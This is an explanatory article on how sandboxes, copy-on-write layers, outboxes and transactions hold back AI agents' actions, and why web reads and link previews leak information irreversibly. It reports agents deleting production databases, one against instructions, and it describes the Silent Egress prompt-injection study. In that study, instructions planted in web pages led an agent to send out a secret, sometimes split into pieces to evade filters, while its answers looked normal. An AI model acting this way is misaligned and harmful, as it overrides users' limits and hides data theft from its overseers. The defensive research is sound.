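# Agent Actions That Cannot Be Staged, and Why Reading Can Be an Irreversible Act

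## How sandboxes, staging and transactions hold back an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser, an e-mail account or a payment service. Much of the software that runs agents holds back their actions so that a person or a program can check them and then release or discard them. The methods come largely from databases and operating systems, where some are more than forty years old, and researchers adapted them to agents in 2025 and 2026. They work well for changes to files but less well for actions that reach other people and other computers. A few actions are unstageable, meaning they cannot wait while the task that needs them continues. A web request discloses information as soon as it is sent, a delayed trade may no longer be worth making, and reading a message cannot be undone.

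Holding back agents' actions became more urgent once agents could change records as well as read them. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that studies data and agents, lists some of the resulting accidents. An agent from the coding company Cursor deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS with a single call, and a Replit agent also deleted a production database, despite instructions not to. The laboratory contrasts these with agents that only read, whose mistakes produce little besides wrong answers. Most designs for holding agents back rely on the same distinction between reading and writing.

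### The agent loop and the tool call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called a harness, sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, which can take hundreds of calls.

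The model never accesses a file or a network itself. It writes a request for an action, and the harness carries it out. Between the request and its effect, other software can refuse, redirect or delay the call, and nearly every mechanism for holding back an agent works at this point. Because the model bases its next step on the last tool's output, software that delays an action has to supply something in place of the result.

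Sandboxes often cover only some of an agent's actions. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users add through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, must enforce their own limits.

### Isolation, staging and transactions

A system can have isolation, staging or transactions without the other two, though discussions of agent safety often conflate them. Isolation limits what an agent can reach. Staging keeps the agent's changes in a private layer until someone or something releases them. A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none does.

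Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company isolates Claude in practice. The Claude chatbot runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, the coding agent, works on the user's own machine inside a sandbox that permits reads, permits writes within the project folder and denies network access by default. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, originally ran inside a full virtual machine with its own operating system. Anthropic built the Claude Code sandbox partly because users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

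A sandbox of this kind keeps no list of pending changes. It only confines the agent to the permitted folder, so any damage to a file there takes effect immediately. It also doesn't help with services that the agent may legitimately use. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen points out that a container with a connection to Gmail can still send e-mail, because the container protects only the machine. The essay proposes staging actions so that e-mails become drafts, deletions become moves to the trash, and posts on Slack, a workplace chat service, go into a review queue.

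The transaction is the oldest of these ideas. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced it to contract law, where either every party is bound or none is. A computer transaction either commits, and all its effects persist, or aborts, and none do. Once it has committed, only another transaction can correct it. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone corrects the error with a second payment, which Gray called a compensating transaction.

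Gray also saw that not every action suits this scheme, and sorted actions accordingly:

- Unprotected actions, such as work on temporary files, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones the system can undo and must undo after an abort.
- Real actions, such as paying out cash or moving an aircraft's wing surfaces, are ones nobody can undo.

Gray required that the real actions of an aborted transaction never become visible to other transactions. A cash dispenser can meet that requirement only by paying out after the decision to commit. Most newer designs for agents apply the same rule to e-mail.

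### A private layer for files

Suppose an agent works in a folder of ten thousand files and changes three. Copying the whole folder first would be safe but wasteful. Copy-on-write instead copies a file only when the agent first changes it.

The version built into Linux, described in Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, stacks two directory trees. The lower tree holds the originals, and the upper tree starts empty. When a program asks for a file, the system looks in the upper tree and falls back on the lower one. When a program opens an original for writing, the system first copies it to the upper tree, and the program edits the copy. When a program deletes an original, the file stays in the lower tree, and the system hides its name by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree. The agent sees an ordinary folder with its own changes in it, while everyone outside still sees the originals.

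Linux's overlay has no built-in way to merge changes back. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adds one in a file system called BranchFS, intended for agents that try several fixes for a bug in parallel and keep whichever passes the tests first. Each attempt gets its own layer of changes. To commit, BranchFS applies the deletions marked in the winning layer, copies that layer's changed files into the parent folder, and then invalidates the rival attempts, because they started from a state that no longer exists. To abort an attempt, it discards that attempt's layer.

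Creating and committing a layer takes little time compared with calling a model. Creating one took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and committing a megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds, while a single model call takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Other systems build on the same idea. *Sandlock* (2026) combines a sandbox with a copy-on-write folder whose changes the operator can commit, discard or keep for later, and *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) extends the method to large binary files, which version-control tools handle badly.

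BranchFS restores only files. Wang and Zheng state that an abort does not undo network traffic, messages between programs or signals to devices, and they suggest, as future work, buffering such actions until commit.

### Snapshots

With a snapshot, the system saves the current state, lets the agent make real changes, and restores the saved state if the result is bad.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simple sandbox that checks each command against a set of rules before deciding whether to run it. It runs read-only commands without taking a snapshot and blocks plainly destructive ones, such as wiping a disk. For all other commands, it copies the project folder, runs the command and checks the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. If the command failed, the sandbox restores the copy; otherwise, it deletes the copy. This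 catches crashes but not commands that succeed in doing the wrong thing, since deleting the wrong folder also returns a success code.

The copying also takes time. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the snapshot and 6.51 seconds with it, for a folder of about 250 megabytes. That is a 39% increase, although the paper reports an overhead of 14.5%. To reduce this overhead, *DeltaBox* (2026) saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint, both in files and in the memory of running programs.

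Commercial tools restore less. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every user prompt and can rewind edits the agent made with its own editing tools, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that rewinding does not restore files changed by shell commands.

While the agent works under a snapshot, its changes are live, so another program can read a bad configuration file and act on it before the rollback. A copy-on-write layer prevents this for files. Neither method helps once something has left the machine. Yan concedes that no snapshot can "un-send" a web request, and proposes compensation for such cases. For example, if the agent has rented a cloud server and a later check fails, the software should also instruct the provider to shut the server down.

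### The outbox

Actions aimed at the outside world can be held in a queue, the counterpart of the private file layer. Programmers call this queue an outbox, and they used it in ordinary business software long before anyone used it for agents.

*Transactional outbox pattern*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a flight-booking service that has to record a booking in its database and notify a separate payment service. If the notification goes out but the database update fails, the payment service charges for a booking that does not exist. If the update succeeds but the notification fails, the customer is not charged. To prevent both errors, the service writes the notification to a table in the same database, in the same transaction as the booking. A separate process reads the table and sends only the messages whose transaction has committed. That process may send a message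 twice, so the receiver has to detect and ignore duplicates.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) brings the outbox to agents and combines it with compensation. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation e-mail. The reservations go out immediately because the agent can cancel them later, although the hotel may charge a fee. The e-mail waits in a software wrapper around the mail tool, and the agent receives an artificial reply that the message is queued. If the flight falls through, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and drops the e-mail.

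In a test, Atomix stopped all 500 e-mails that should not go out and released all 500 that should. Someone had to label e-mail as irreversible in advance, because the software does not detect this automatically. The reservations are less private than the e-mail, even if they are later cancelled, because the hotel sees the booking before the transaction commits.

The artificial reply lets the agent carry on, but it can also give the agent a false belief. As miclchen observes, an agent that believes it has sent a message may write a follow-up to someone who never received the original. Telling the agent that the message is pending avoids this, but then the agent has to plan around events that may not happen.

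### Cordon

Few research systems offer even part of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, examined 435 works and found any rollback mechanism in only 27. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the fuller designs, which puts a private file layer and an outbox into one transaction and adds a check that covers the whole task.

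Their running example is an agent diagnosing an outage. It reads application logs that contain an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another). It then runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step looks reasonable, but the sequence is dangerous because material from a file containing a secret ends up in a message to other people.

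Cordon intercepts each call as the harness dispatches it:

| Step | What happens at once | What waits for commit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | The read runs, and Cordon tracks the result | Nothing |
| Summarise the failures | The commands run in a temporary copy of the project | Any files the commands change, in the shadow state |
| Write the repair note | The agent can read its own note | The note, in the shadow state |
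| Notify the engineers | Nothing leaves | The Slack message, in the outbox |

The shadow state is Cordon's private file layer. Each outbox entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content came from, and whether the agent has authority to send it. Cordon also keeps a graph of how data was derived, which here links the logs to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. Cordon treats the summary as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it word for word, so it can catch a leak that a scanner looking for the literal key would miss. The drawback is that it treats a harmless summary of the same logs as derived from a secret too.

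At the end of the task Cordon validates everything together. Chen and colleagues write the rule as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the transaction, E its external effects, and W and D its local writes and deletions. Cₜ is the set of constraints in force at time t, which cover what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and what policy allows. A transaction may commit only if it satisfies those constraints, its external effects are all still pending, and Cordon can still undo its local changes. One policy forbids any path in the graph from a secret to an unauthorised destination, so the outcome in the example depends on whether the Slack channel is authorised to receive material from those logs.

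If validation succeeds, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to do, moves the note into the real project folder, and releases the message. If validation fails, it discards the note and cancels the message. It can also hold the message for a person to approve. After a crash, Cordon uses the list to finish or reverse the file changes, and it resends a message only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt never completed.

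Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows they had built. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapters they modelled on existing defences, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

The margin comes from the paper's own test suite, which crosses nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, among them leaked secrets, writes to sensitive files and mass deletions. Cordon's rules target exactly such risks. The figure of 14 adds up results for nine defences that faced five cases each, so it is not the score of any one product and does not show how several defences would do together. The experiment is good evidence that a check over the whole task can detect dangers that a check on one call cannot, but weak evidence about how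 often Cordon would stop an attacker who had studied its rules.

The agent did not seem to do worse on ordinary tasks. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, its success rate rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on one and stayed at 100% on the other. Including the wait for approval, the mean time for a risky workflow rose from about 26 seconds to 31 when the reviewer approved everything, and fell to 24 when the reviewer rejected the risky steps, because the rejections ended the runs early.

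Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to restore the files in 15 trials, which used five scripted failures and no model calls. The whole sequence of failed step, rollback and a check that work could resume took about 179 milliseconds. Cordon left no differences and the task resumed in all 15 trials, whereas the ordinary restore commands in Git, the standard version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences and the task could not resume in any trial.

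Chen and colleagues promise rollback only for local state that passes through Cordon. If a plug-in changes something by a route Cordon cannot observe, the guarantee does not apply, and Cordon either blocks the operation or records that it crossed the boundary. Once a message has left the outbox, only an audit record and perhaps a compensating action remain.

These systems restrict reads less than writes. Cordon runs read-only operations immediately and tracks their results in case a later step uses them. Yan's rules let reads skip the snapshot, and miclchen would approve them automatically because there is "nothing to undo", while granting that a search query might reveal what the agent is after. This is sensible for a file on the agent's own machine, but a web search does not fit easily into either the file layer or the outbox. It changes no local file, so the shadow state has nothing to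 hold. It is also a network request, which under Cordon's model should wait for commit. Queuing the search would leave the agent without the results it needs to continue, but sending it gives the search company the query before validation begins.

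## What makes an action impossible to stage

For most actions, the runtime (the software that carries out an agent's calls) can delay the effects, imitate the result or undo the action afterwards, so they do not pose the dilemma of the web search. An action may allow only one of these options.

### Four properties

Suppose an agent requests an action at three o'clock and the runtime will commit the whole task at five. What the runtime can do with the request depends on four properties of the action:

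- It is deferrable if it is worth as much to the task when it takes effect at five as it would have been at three. A monthly report can usually wait two hours, while an order to buy shares at the three o'clock price cannot.
- It is simulable if the runtime can give the agent a stand-in result that serves as well as the real one until five. The reply "message queued" is enough for an agent that only has to send the report. An agent comparing air fares needs the real fares.
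- It is reversible if, once it has taken effect, some available step restores the earlier state at acceptable cost. The earlier state includes what outside parties know, meaning any people, servers or markets beyond the runtime's control that can observe the action and react to it.
- It is compensable if a later action can make up for it without erasing it, as a refund makes up for an overcharge.

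Deferrability is about an action's effect and simulability about its result, and either can fail alone. An agent buying shares could carry on with a stand-in reply that the order has gone through, but the order itself cannot wait. A request for an encyclopedia article would probably return the same text at five as at three, but the agent needs the text to write its next paragraph. Staging requires both properties, so

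unstageable(a) ⇔ ¬deferrable(a) ∨ ¬simulable(a)

An action is unstageable if it cannot be delayed, or if no placeholder result would be adequate during the delay. Compensation does not change whether an action is unstageable or irreversible, but it affects how much harm an irreversible action leaves behind.

The runtime could also stop the agent at three until a person approves the action. That is an approval prompt rather than staging, because the task cannot continue in the meantime. The reviewer also has less information than at a commit check, because the rest of the task has not happened yet.

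Whether an action has each of the four properties depends on the task. An e-mail is easy to stage if sending it is the last step of a task, but it cannot be staged if it contains a question and the agent needs the answer to continue.

### Unstageable and irreversible actions

It is easy to run the two ideas together, since the most worrying actions are both unstageable and irreversible. But all four combinations occur:

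| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Stageable** | An edit to a local file | A final e-mail, queued until the task ends |
| **Unstageable** | A refundable booking whose confirmation the next step needs (largely reversible) | A web query containing confidential details |

File edits are easy to stage because a copy-on-write layer gives the agent a perfect substitute for the real file. Even after the edit is committed, a backup can restore the original.

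The e-mail becomes irreversible only when it leaves the outbox. Until then it can be cancelled without consequence, and none of the agent's remaining work depends on a reply.

A hotel booking can be impossible to stage but still reversible. Suppose the next step is a visa application that asks for the hotel's confirmation number. The runtime cannot invent a number, because the consulate may check it, so the agent has to make the booking before the task is complete. If the application then fails, the agent cancels and gets the money back. The hotel still knows that the guest planned to come, which hardly matters for a family holiday. It could matter a great deal to a company planning a secret takeover of a firm in the same town, which makes the booking irreversible for that company.

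Suppose an agent at a law firm searches for a client's name together with the word "insolvency". The agent needs the results to continue its work, and it cannot make the search company delete the query after sending it.

These differences determine when a check has to happen. The runtime can wait until the end of the task to check the file edit and the e-mail. If it checks the booking late, cancelling repairs most of the damage. It has to check the query before sending it, without knowing what the agent will do with the answer.

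### Real actions, sagas and compensation

Early transaction theory already recognized that some actions cannot be undone, but it dealt mainly with actions that could be delayed. Gray's scheme holds real actions, such as paying out cash, in a log until the transaction commits.

Staging works for a cash dispenser because the customer can wait, but it does not work for an irreversible action that the transaction needs immediately.

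Reads play little part in the scheme. Gray noted that a database need not log them because they do not change the object. But in systems that store every past version of a record along with its times, he added, reading a record updates its timestamp, so "reads are writes". He also could not see how to fit reading a physical device, such as the control rods of a nuclear reactor, into a model built on versions, because such a read happens at a real moment.

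Gray illustrated where transactions break down with a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each booking is a complete transaction with another company, and the travel agent cannot abort it alone. Gray proposed that every such step return the name and details of its compensating transaction, which the system would keep in a log and run if the trip fell through. If all else failed, the compensation might be to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

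Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed a similar arrangement, but to keep long transactions from holding database resources and delaying shorter ones. A saga is a long transaction that programmers can write as a sequence of smaller transactions, with other users' transactions running in between. The database guarantees that either every part completes or compensating transactions amend the parts that did. However, other programs can read and act on a part's results as soon as that part commits. A saga therefore suits the refundable booking but doesn't help with the confidential query, because the harm happens as soon as someone sees it.

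Compensation can also correct the records without undoing the damage. Lindsay's example in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008) is a fired missile, for which the compensation might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Theory gives limited help in judging when compensation is good enough, because the survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* describes many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory. Calling an action compensable is therefore of little use until someone specifies who the compensation must satisfy and what would satisfy them.

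### Output commit and messages to the outside

In System R, an experimental IBM database of the 1970s, transactions covered the records but not the messages. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) contains a sample program for a bank transfer. The program debits one account, credits another, displays a message that the transfer is done, and then commits. System R could restore the accounts after a crash, but it sent messages through the operating system's ordinary terminal routines, which had no recovery. A crash between the message and the commit would therefore leave a customer with confirmation of a transfer that the database had undone.

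Gray and colleagues called this a major design error and discussed it under the heading "Message Recovery, an Oversight". Their remedy was in effect an outbox, with the commit process coordinating message delivery.

Another example in the same paper shows why that remedy cannot cover every message. A ticket agent books a journey of several flights, and the program displays a new screen after each one. The program can hold the printed ticket until commit, but it can't hold the screens, because the ticket agent has to look at one before choosing the next flight. System R let the program return to an earlier point if a flight turned out to be unavailable. This restores the database, but the ticket agent still knows what was on the screen. That is harmless in an airline office, where the ticket agent is supposed to see the flights.

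Distributed systems researchers call the general difficulty the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) treats everything outside the system as a single special process that never fails and can never roll back. A printer, for example, cannot take back a character it has printed. Before the system sends a message to this outside process, it must be able to recover the state from which it sends the message. Otherwise a cash machine might pay out, crash, and restart with no record of the payment.

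A system that solves the output commit problem can recover the state from which it sent a message, even after a failure, but it can still send a message that it should never have sent. Staging layers for agents need both this older guarantee and a check on content.

Elnozahy and colleagues also point out that after a system rolls back, the outside world may be unable to resend the inputs it sent before. Systems usually guard against this by saving each input to reliable storage before the program processes it.

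A web request involves both difficulties, because the request is an output the runtime can't recall and the page that comes back is an input that may be different next time. Saving the page lets an agent repeat its work from the same material after a rollback, but it doesn't undo the request, which the website has already received. Databases could treat a read as harmless because the reader and the data were inside the same system, whereas an agent's read often sends a request out of its system and brings data in from outside.

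### Reversibility in recent agent taxonomies

Three papers from 2026 classify the actions of AI agents by whether anyone can take them back. They disagree about e-mail, yet all three let reads through with little or no attention:

| Source | Basis of classification | A sent e-mail | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Effect on the outside world | Compensable, by sending a correction | Harmless; no undo needed |
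| Kang and colleagues | Quality of the best path back, from 0 to 1 | Scores 0 | No score; exempt from the check |
| Metere | Whether the runtime alone can restore the earlier state | Irreversible | Not marked either way |

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) want agents to adapt when a user changes a request halfway through. They sort actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action is normally called idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and they use this as their formal condition. They also say that idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, which does not follow, since deleting a file is idempotent but removes the file. Their examples of idempotent actions are reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page.

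They then measure a task's flexibility by its reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for task T

For an agent that can read files, create files, fetch web pages and send e-mail, the ratio is 3/4. If fetching a page counts as irreversible because it may disclose something, the ratio falls to 1/2. The ratio is also based on tools rather than calls, so it is the same for an agent that sends one e-mail as for one that sends a hundred.

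The classification helps with replanning. When the user changed the request, an agent that went back only as far as the first conflicting action threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for one that started over. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale. But the tools were simulated, and Zhai and colleagues had assigned each one its class in advance. The result supports using the classes to plan, but it doesn't show whether a web fetch belongs in the harmless class.

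A graded score replaces these classes in the work of Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*. Before an agent changes anything, their software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, and scores each step. An exact inverse receives the full weight w, which expresses a human expert's confidence in the entry. A step that only compensates receives

φ = w × (1 − loss)

where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.855. Using up something irreplaceable scores zero, as does any outbound message. The whole sequence scores as low as its weakest step, and the software refuses changes that score below 0.80. Tools whose names begin with words such as "get", "search" and "find" have no entry, because they do not change any record.

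Kang and colleagues tried this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. It often lowered the score in the shop, where it blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse a request, since people often want permanent changes. On the airline tasks, a version that refused nearly every change gained 0.087 over its baseline, about as much as the full system, which gained 0.080 over its own, so the experiment does not show that grading reversibility adds anything to plain caution.

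*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) defines an action as irreversible if the runtime cannot, on its own, restore the earlier state of whatever the action affected. The same file write is therefore reversible if the runtime routes it through a buffer that can roll it back, and irreversible if it bypasses the buffer. This is the most practical of the three definitions because the runtime can always identify which route it chose.

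Metere also requires every capability to be tagged as reversible or irreversible, but the proposed list does not tag file reading or network access. The accompanying audit, which compares changes in a set of files with a log of approved actions, has a similar gap. In simulations it caught the planted fault in all 21,600 faulty runs and raised no alarm in 5,400 clean ones, but an agent that reads a secret and transmits it through a hidden channel changes no file, so it passes the audit. Metere acknowledges this limit and would leave it to separate software that tracks data flow.

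All three schemes check for changes in files, bookings and other records. Searching or fetching a page also changes the world by giving information to the search company or website, but that information is in logs the runtime cannot access. If Zhai and colleagues included those logs in their world state, fetching a page would count as changing it.

### The objection that time always passes

Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, since even restoring a file takes time, uses electricity and leaves a line in a log. But a runtime needs a narrower definition, because it has to treat some actions differently from others. Metere argues that if a person must approve every irreversible call by every unverified add-on, busy operators end up approving everything. Defining all calls as irreversible would make that worse.

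The word "reversible" becomes useful when someone states whose knowledge and circumstances count, what they stand to lose, and how much time and effort a restoration may take. For example, an agent might change a configuration file and change it back two seconds later. If only the user counts as an observer, the edit is reversible within two seconds. But if a server reloads the file every second and has already deleted data because of the new setting, restoring the file doesn't restore the earlier state.

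A failed action can also take time that the agent can't recover. Zhai and colleagues leave time out of their model as a sunk cost because, they argue, it plays no role in decisions about rollback. That is reasonable when the agent is choosing how far back to go, since the time is gone whichever point it picks. But time does matter when a tax return is due at five o'clock and a failed attempt would take an hour to undo. Kang and colleagues partly account for this, since the losses that lower their score can include a shift in ordering, measured in days.

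The choice of observers and acceptable costs is a matter of judgment, but once it is made, reversibility is a matter of fact. If a law firm has decided that a client's affairs must stay hidden from outsiders, a search containing the client's name has disclosed something. The danger is listing too few observers, because every web fetch looks harmless if the list contains only the company's own database.

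### Why "inherently" depends on a boundary

Calling an action inherently irreversible assumes a boundary between the state that the runtime can restore by itself and everything else. Elnozahy and colleagues show why the position of that boundary matters. If one program sends a message to another and then rolls back to a point before it sent the message, the receiver has to roll back too, or the system will have a record of receiving a message that was never sent. Such rollbacks can spread from program to program until all the work is lost, but they do restore a consistent state. An identical message sent to a printer can't be undone this way, because the printer can't be rolled back.

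Moving the boundary therefore changes whether an action counts as reversible or stageable. A payment to a simulated bank inside the sandbox is reversible, while the same call to a real bank may not be. A web lookup cannot be staged when the only copy of the page is on someone else's server, but an agent with a local copy of an encyclopedia can read an article without sending anything. In principle the boundary could grow to include real banks and websites, although they might not agree to roll back. It is questionable whether even the agent's own memory belongs inside the boundary. Zhai and colleagues treat it as always restorable by deleting recent text from the model's context, which assumes that the agent has not stored what it learned anywhere else.

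For most agents today, the boundary contains some files, a few running programs and perhaps a database. Outside it, four things commonly prevent an action from being staged or reversed. The first is disclosure. A search query can reveal a client's troubles, and the agent can't get the results without sending it. The second is change at the source. For example, a single-use link stops working once the agent opens it, which is the only way to see the contents. The third is people's reactions. An agent that asks a colleague a question needs the real reply, and by then the colleague may have acted on what the question revealed. The fourth is a deadline. A bid in an auction that closes at four is worthless if the runtime doesn't commit it until five.

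## Why fetching information can disclose information

The claim that an agent can disclose what it is working on simply by looking things up rests on three premises:

1. To read from an outside party, the agent has to send that party a request.
2. What the request contains depends on what the agent knows.
3. The recipient can keep the request.

It follows that a read can give an outside party knowledge that no rollback retrieves.

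### Testing the premises

The first premise has exceptions, such as a local copy of an encyclopedia or a news service that sends every subscriber the same feed and doesn't learn which story each one reads. Someone earlier asked to download the copy or join the feed, but that request had nothing to do with the agent's present task. The premise holds for anything not already inside the boundary, including air fares, court records and most of the live web.

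The second premise can fail too. If an agent fetches the same weather page at seven every morning, whatever its user is doing, the request reveals nothing about the user's day. More generally, a request discloses nothing if the agent was equally likely to send it regardless of what it knew. Research requests rarely meet this condition, because the agent chooses each search based on the task and the previous results. But some searches depend on that information less than others. A law firm's agent, for example, can search for "insolvency procedure" without the client's name and may still learn what it needs.

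The third premise concerns what recipients can do. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. Some sites delete their logs or promise not to keep any, but the runtime can't check or enforce this. A stored request does little harm if it contains nothing new to the recipient. For example, a search company that already hosts the law firm's e-mail may learn little from the firm's searches.

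The argument therefore shows that a read can disclose information, but not how much. The amount ranges from nothing, when the agent fetches the daily weather page, to a whole document, when it pastes one into a search box.

### Where the information sits

Different outsiders can observe different parts of a request. Suppose the law firm's agent is researching a client's money troubles:

| Part of the request | Who can observe it | What it might reveal |
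|---|---|---|
| The address | The website | Text inside the address, such as a client's reference number |
| The search terms | The search company | The client's name beside the word "insolvency" |
| The domain-name lookup | The network operator | That the agent is visiting an insolvency court's site |
| The timing | The website and the network operator | That the work began an hour after a board meeting |
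| The choice of page | The website | Which rescue plan the firm is considering |

A web page's address, or URL, identifies the site and the page, and it can also carry text for the site to process, such as search terms. The site receives whatever the agent puts in the address, even if the page doesn't exist and the agent sees only an error message.

Encryption hides a page's full address and contents from the networks that carry the traffic, but it usually doesn't hide the name of the site. Before a computer contacts a site, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system, often with an unencrypted message. The opening message of the encrypted connection usually contains the name too. Because the lookup comes first, a check that examines only the page request may run after the site's name has left the machine.

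Site names alone can reveal a good deal about a user. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider could infer from seeing which domains an agent contacts, in what order and when, but no search terms or page contents. A research agent visits 70 to 140 domains for a single question, which makes its traffic easy to identify and informative. The researchers used pairs of questions and browsing traces to build a model that guesses the question from the trace, then applied it to new traces. By their own measure of similarity in meaning, the guesses recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the original questions. From several sessions by the same simulated user, the attack recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

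The attack assumes that the user has no encrypted domain lookups, virtual private network or similar protection. Still, many people run agents on their own machines for privacy, which puts the browsing traffic on their own connection. Defences such as visiting fewer distinctive sites or adding decoy traffic reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29%, with little effect on the agents' work.

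Web agents also disclose information through their behaviour on a site, and *SPILLage* (2026) distinguishes this from what they write there. For example, an agent that filters hotels by wheelchair access discloses something about the traveller without typing anything.

### Harmless searches that add up

Several searches can disclose a fact that none of them discloses alone. Lawyers and security researchers call this the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured it in research agents using 1,001 tasks, most of which require an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. A second AI model, acting as an observer, saw only the web searches, in order, and tried to work out what the private documents contained.

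In one example, an agent searches the web twice for the growth in a shop's online traffic in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in the shop's private files. The next question depends on that answer, so the agent's next web search includes the figure. An observer who puts the searches together can infer how fast the shop's traffic grew, although no single search contains that fact.

These agents leaked information without anyone attacking or steering them. With a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the observer got at least one private fact wholly or partly right in 34.0% of tasks. Training the model only to complete more tasks raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3% but also raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because the agent searched more. When the researchers added a penalty for searches that revealed private information, the success rate was 58.1% and leakage fell to 6.5%. Instructing the original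 model to protect private information lowered leakage only to 25.5%.

The model trained with the penalty searched the web more than the untrained model, 5.1 times per task compared with 3.8, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%. This bears on the second premise because it shows that an agent can make its requests depend much less on private knowledge and still find what it needs.

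The leakage figures also depend on how capable the observer is. On a subset of 100 tasks, the original observer model found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained agent's runs, while a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, found them in 14.3%. A recipient that keeps the searches can reanalyse them later with a better model. But Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents into leaking and let the observer see every search, so ordinary use may leak less.

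The mosaic effect makes it hard to choose when to check for disclosure. Checking each search in isolation misses what the searches reveal together, but checking the whole task, as Cordon does at commit, would detect this only after the searches had been sent.

### Link previews

An agent can disclose information without fetching anything itself. When someone posts a link in a chat application, the application often fetches the page automatically to show a preview with its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link whose address contains private text, the application sends that text to the website before anyone clicks.

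Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, described this risk for Slack, where software that posts a message can switch off previews for it. The security company PromptArmor later found the same problem with agents that people use through messaging apps. One such agent, OpenClaw, was exposed by default on Telegram.

An outbox prevents a link preview only if it holds the message containing the link. A runtime might reasonably queue messages to other people but let the agent reply freely to its own user. If the chat application generates previews, a link in that reply can trigger a request to a stranger's server.

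Previews can also let a page's owner add text to the model's prompt without the user seeing it. Many assistants automatically fetch any address a user mentions and add the page's title and description to the prompt.

### Silent Egress

That text can include instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions in a web page could make an agent send out private data while its answer to the user looked normal. Egress is the security term for data leaving over a network.

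The researchers, who work at eBay, ran everything on local machines with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. They put a made-up secret in the model's context and had the user ask for a summary of a page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. They varied where on the page the instruction appeared (four places), whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

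The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer contained no sign of the leak, so a person who reviewed only that answer would have approved it.

Splitting the secret made each request look less suspicious. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data, the researchers' main measure of leakage in a single request, fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Part of the drop came from attacks that failed altogether, because the model had to follow more complicated instructions. Across the reported combinations, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 99% of runs when asked to send the whole secret at once and in 77% when asked to send it in pieces.

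The paper's definition counts any fragment of the secret as a leak, and it counts a leak in the first request as one within the first three. The figure for the first three requests should therefore be at least as high as the figure for the first, but for split secrets it is lower, at 15.8%, so the measurement evidently didn't follow the definition. The result supports the view that a filter looking for a complete secret in one request will miss pieces of it, but the 73% figure does not show that 73% less information escaped.

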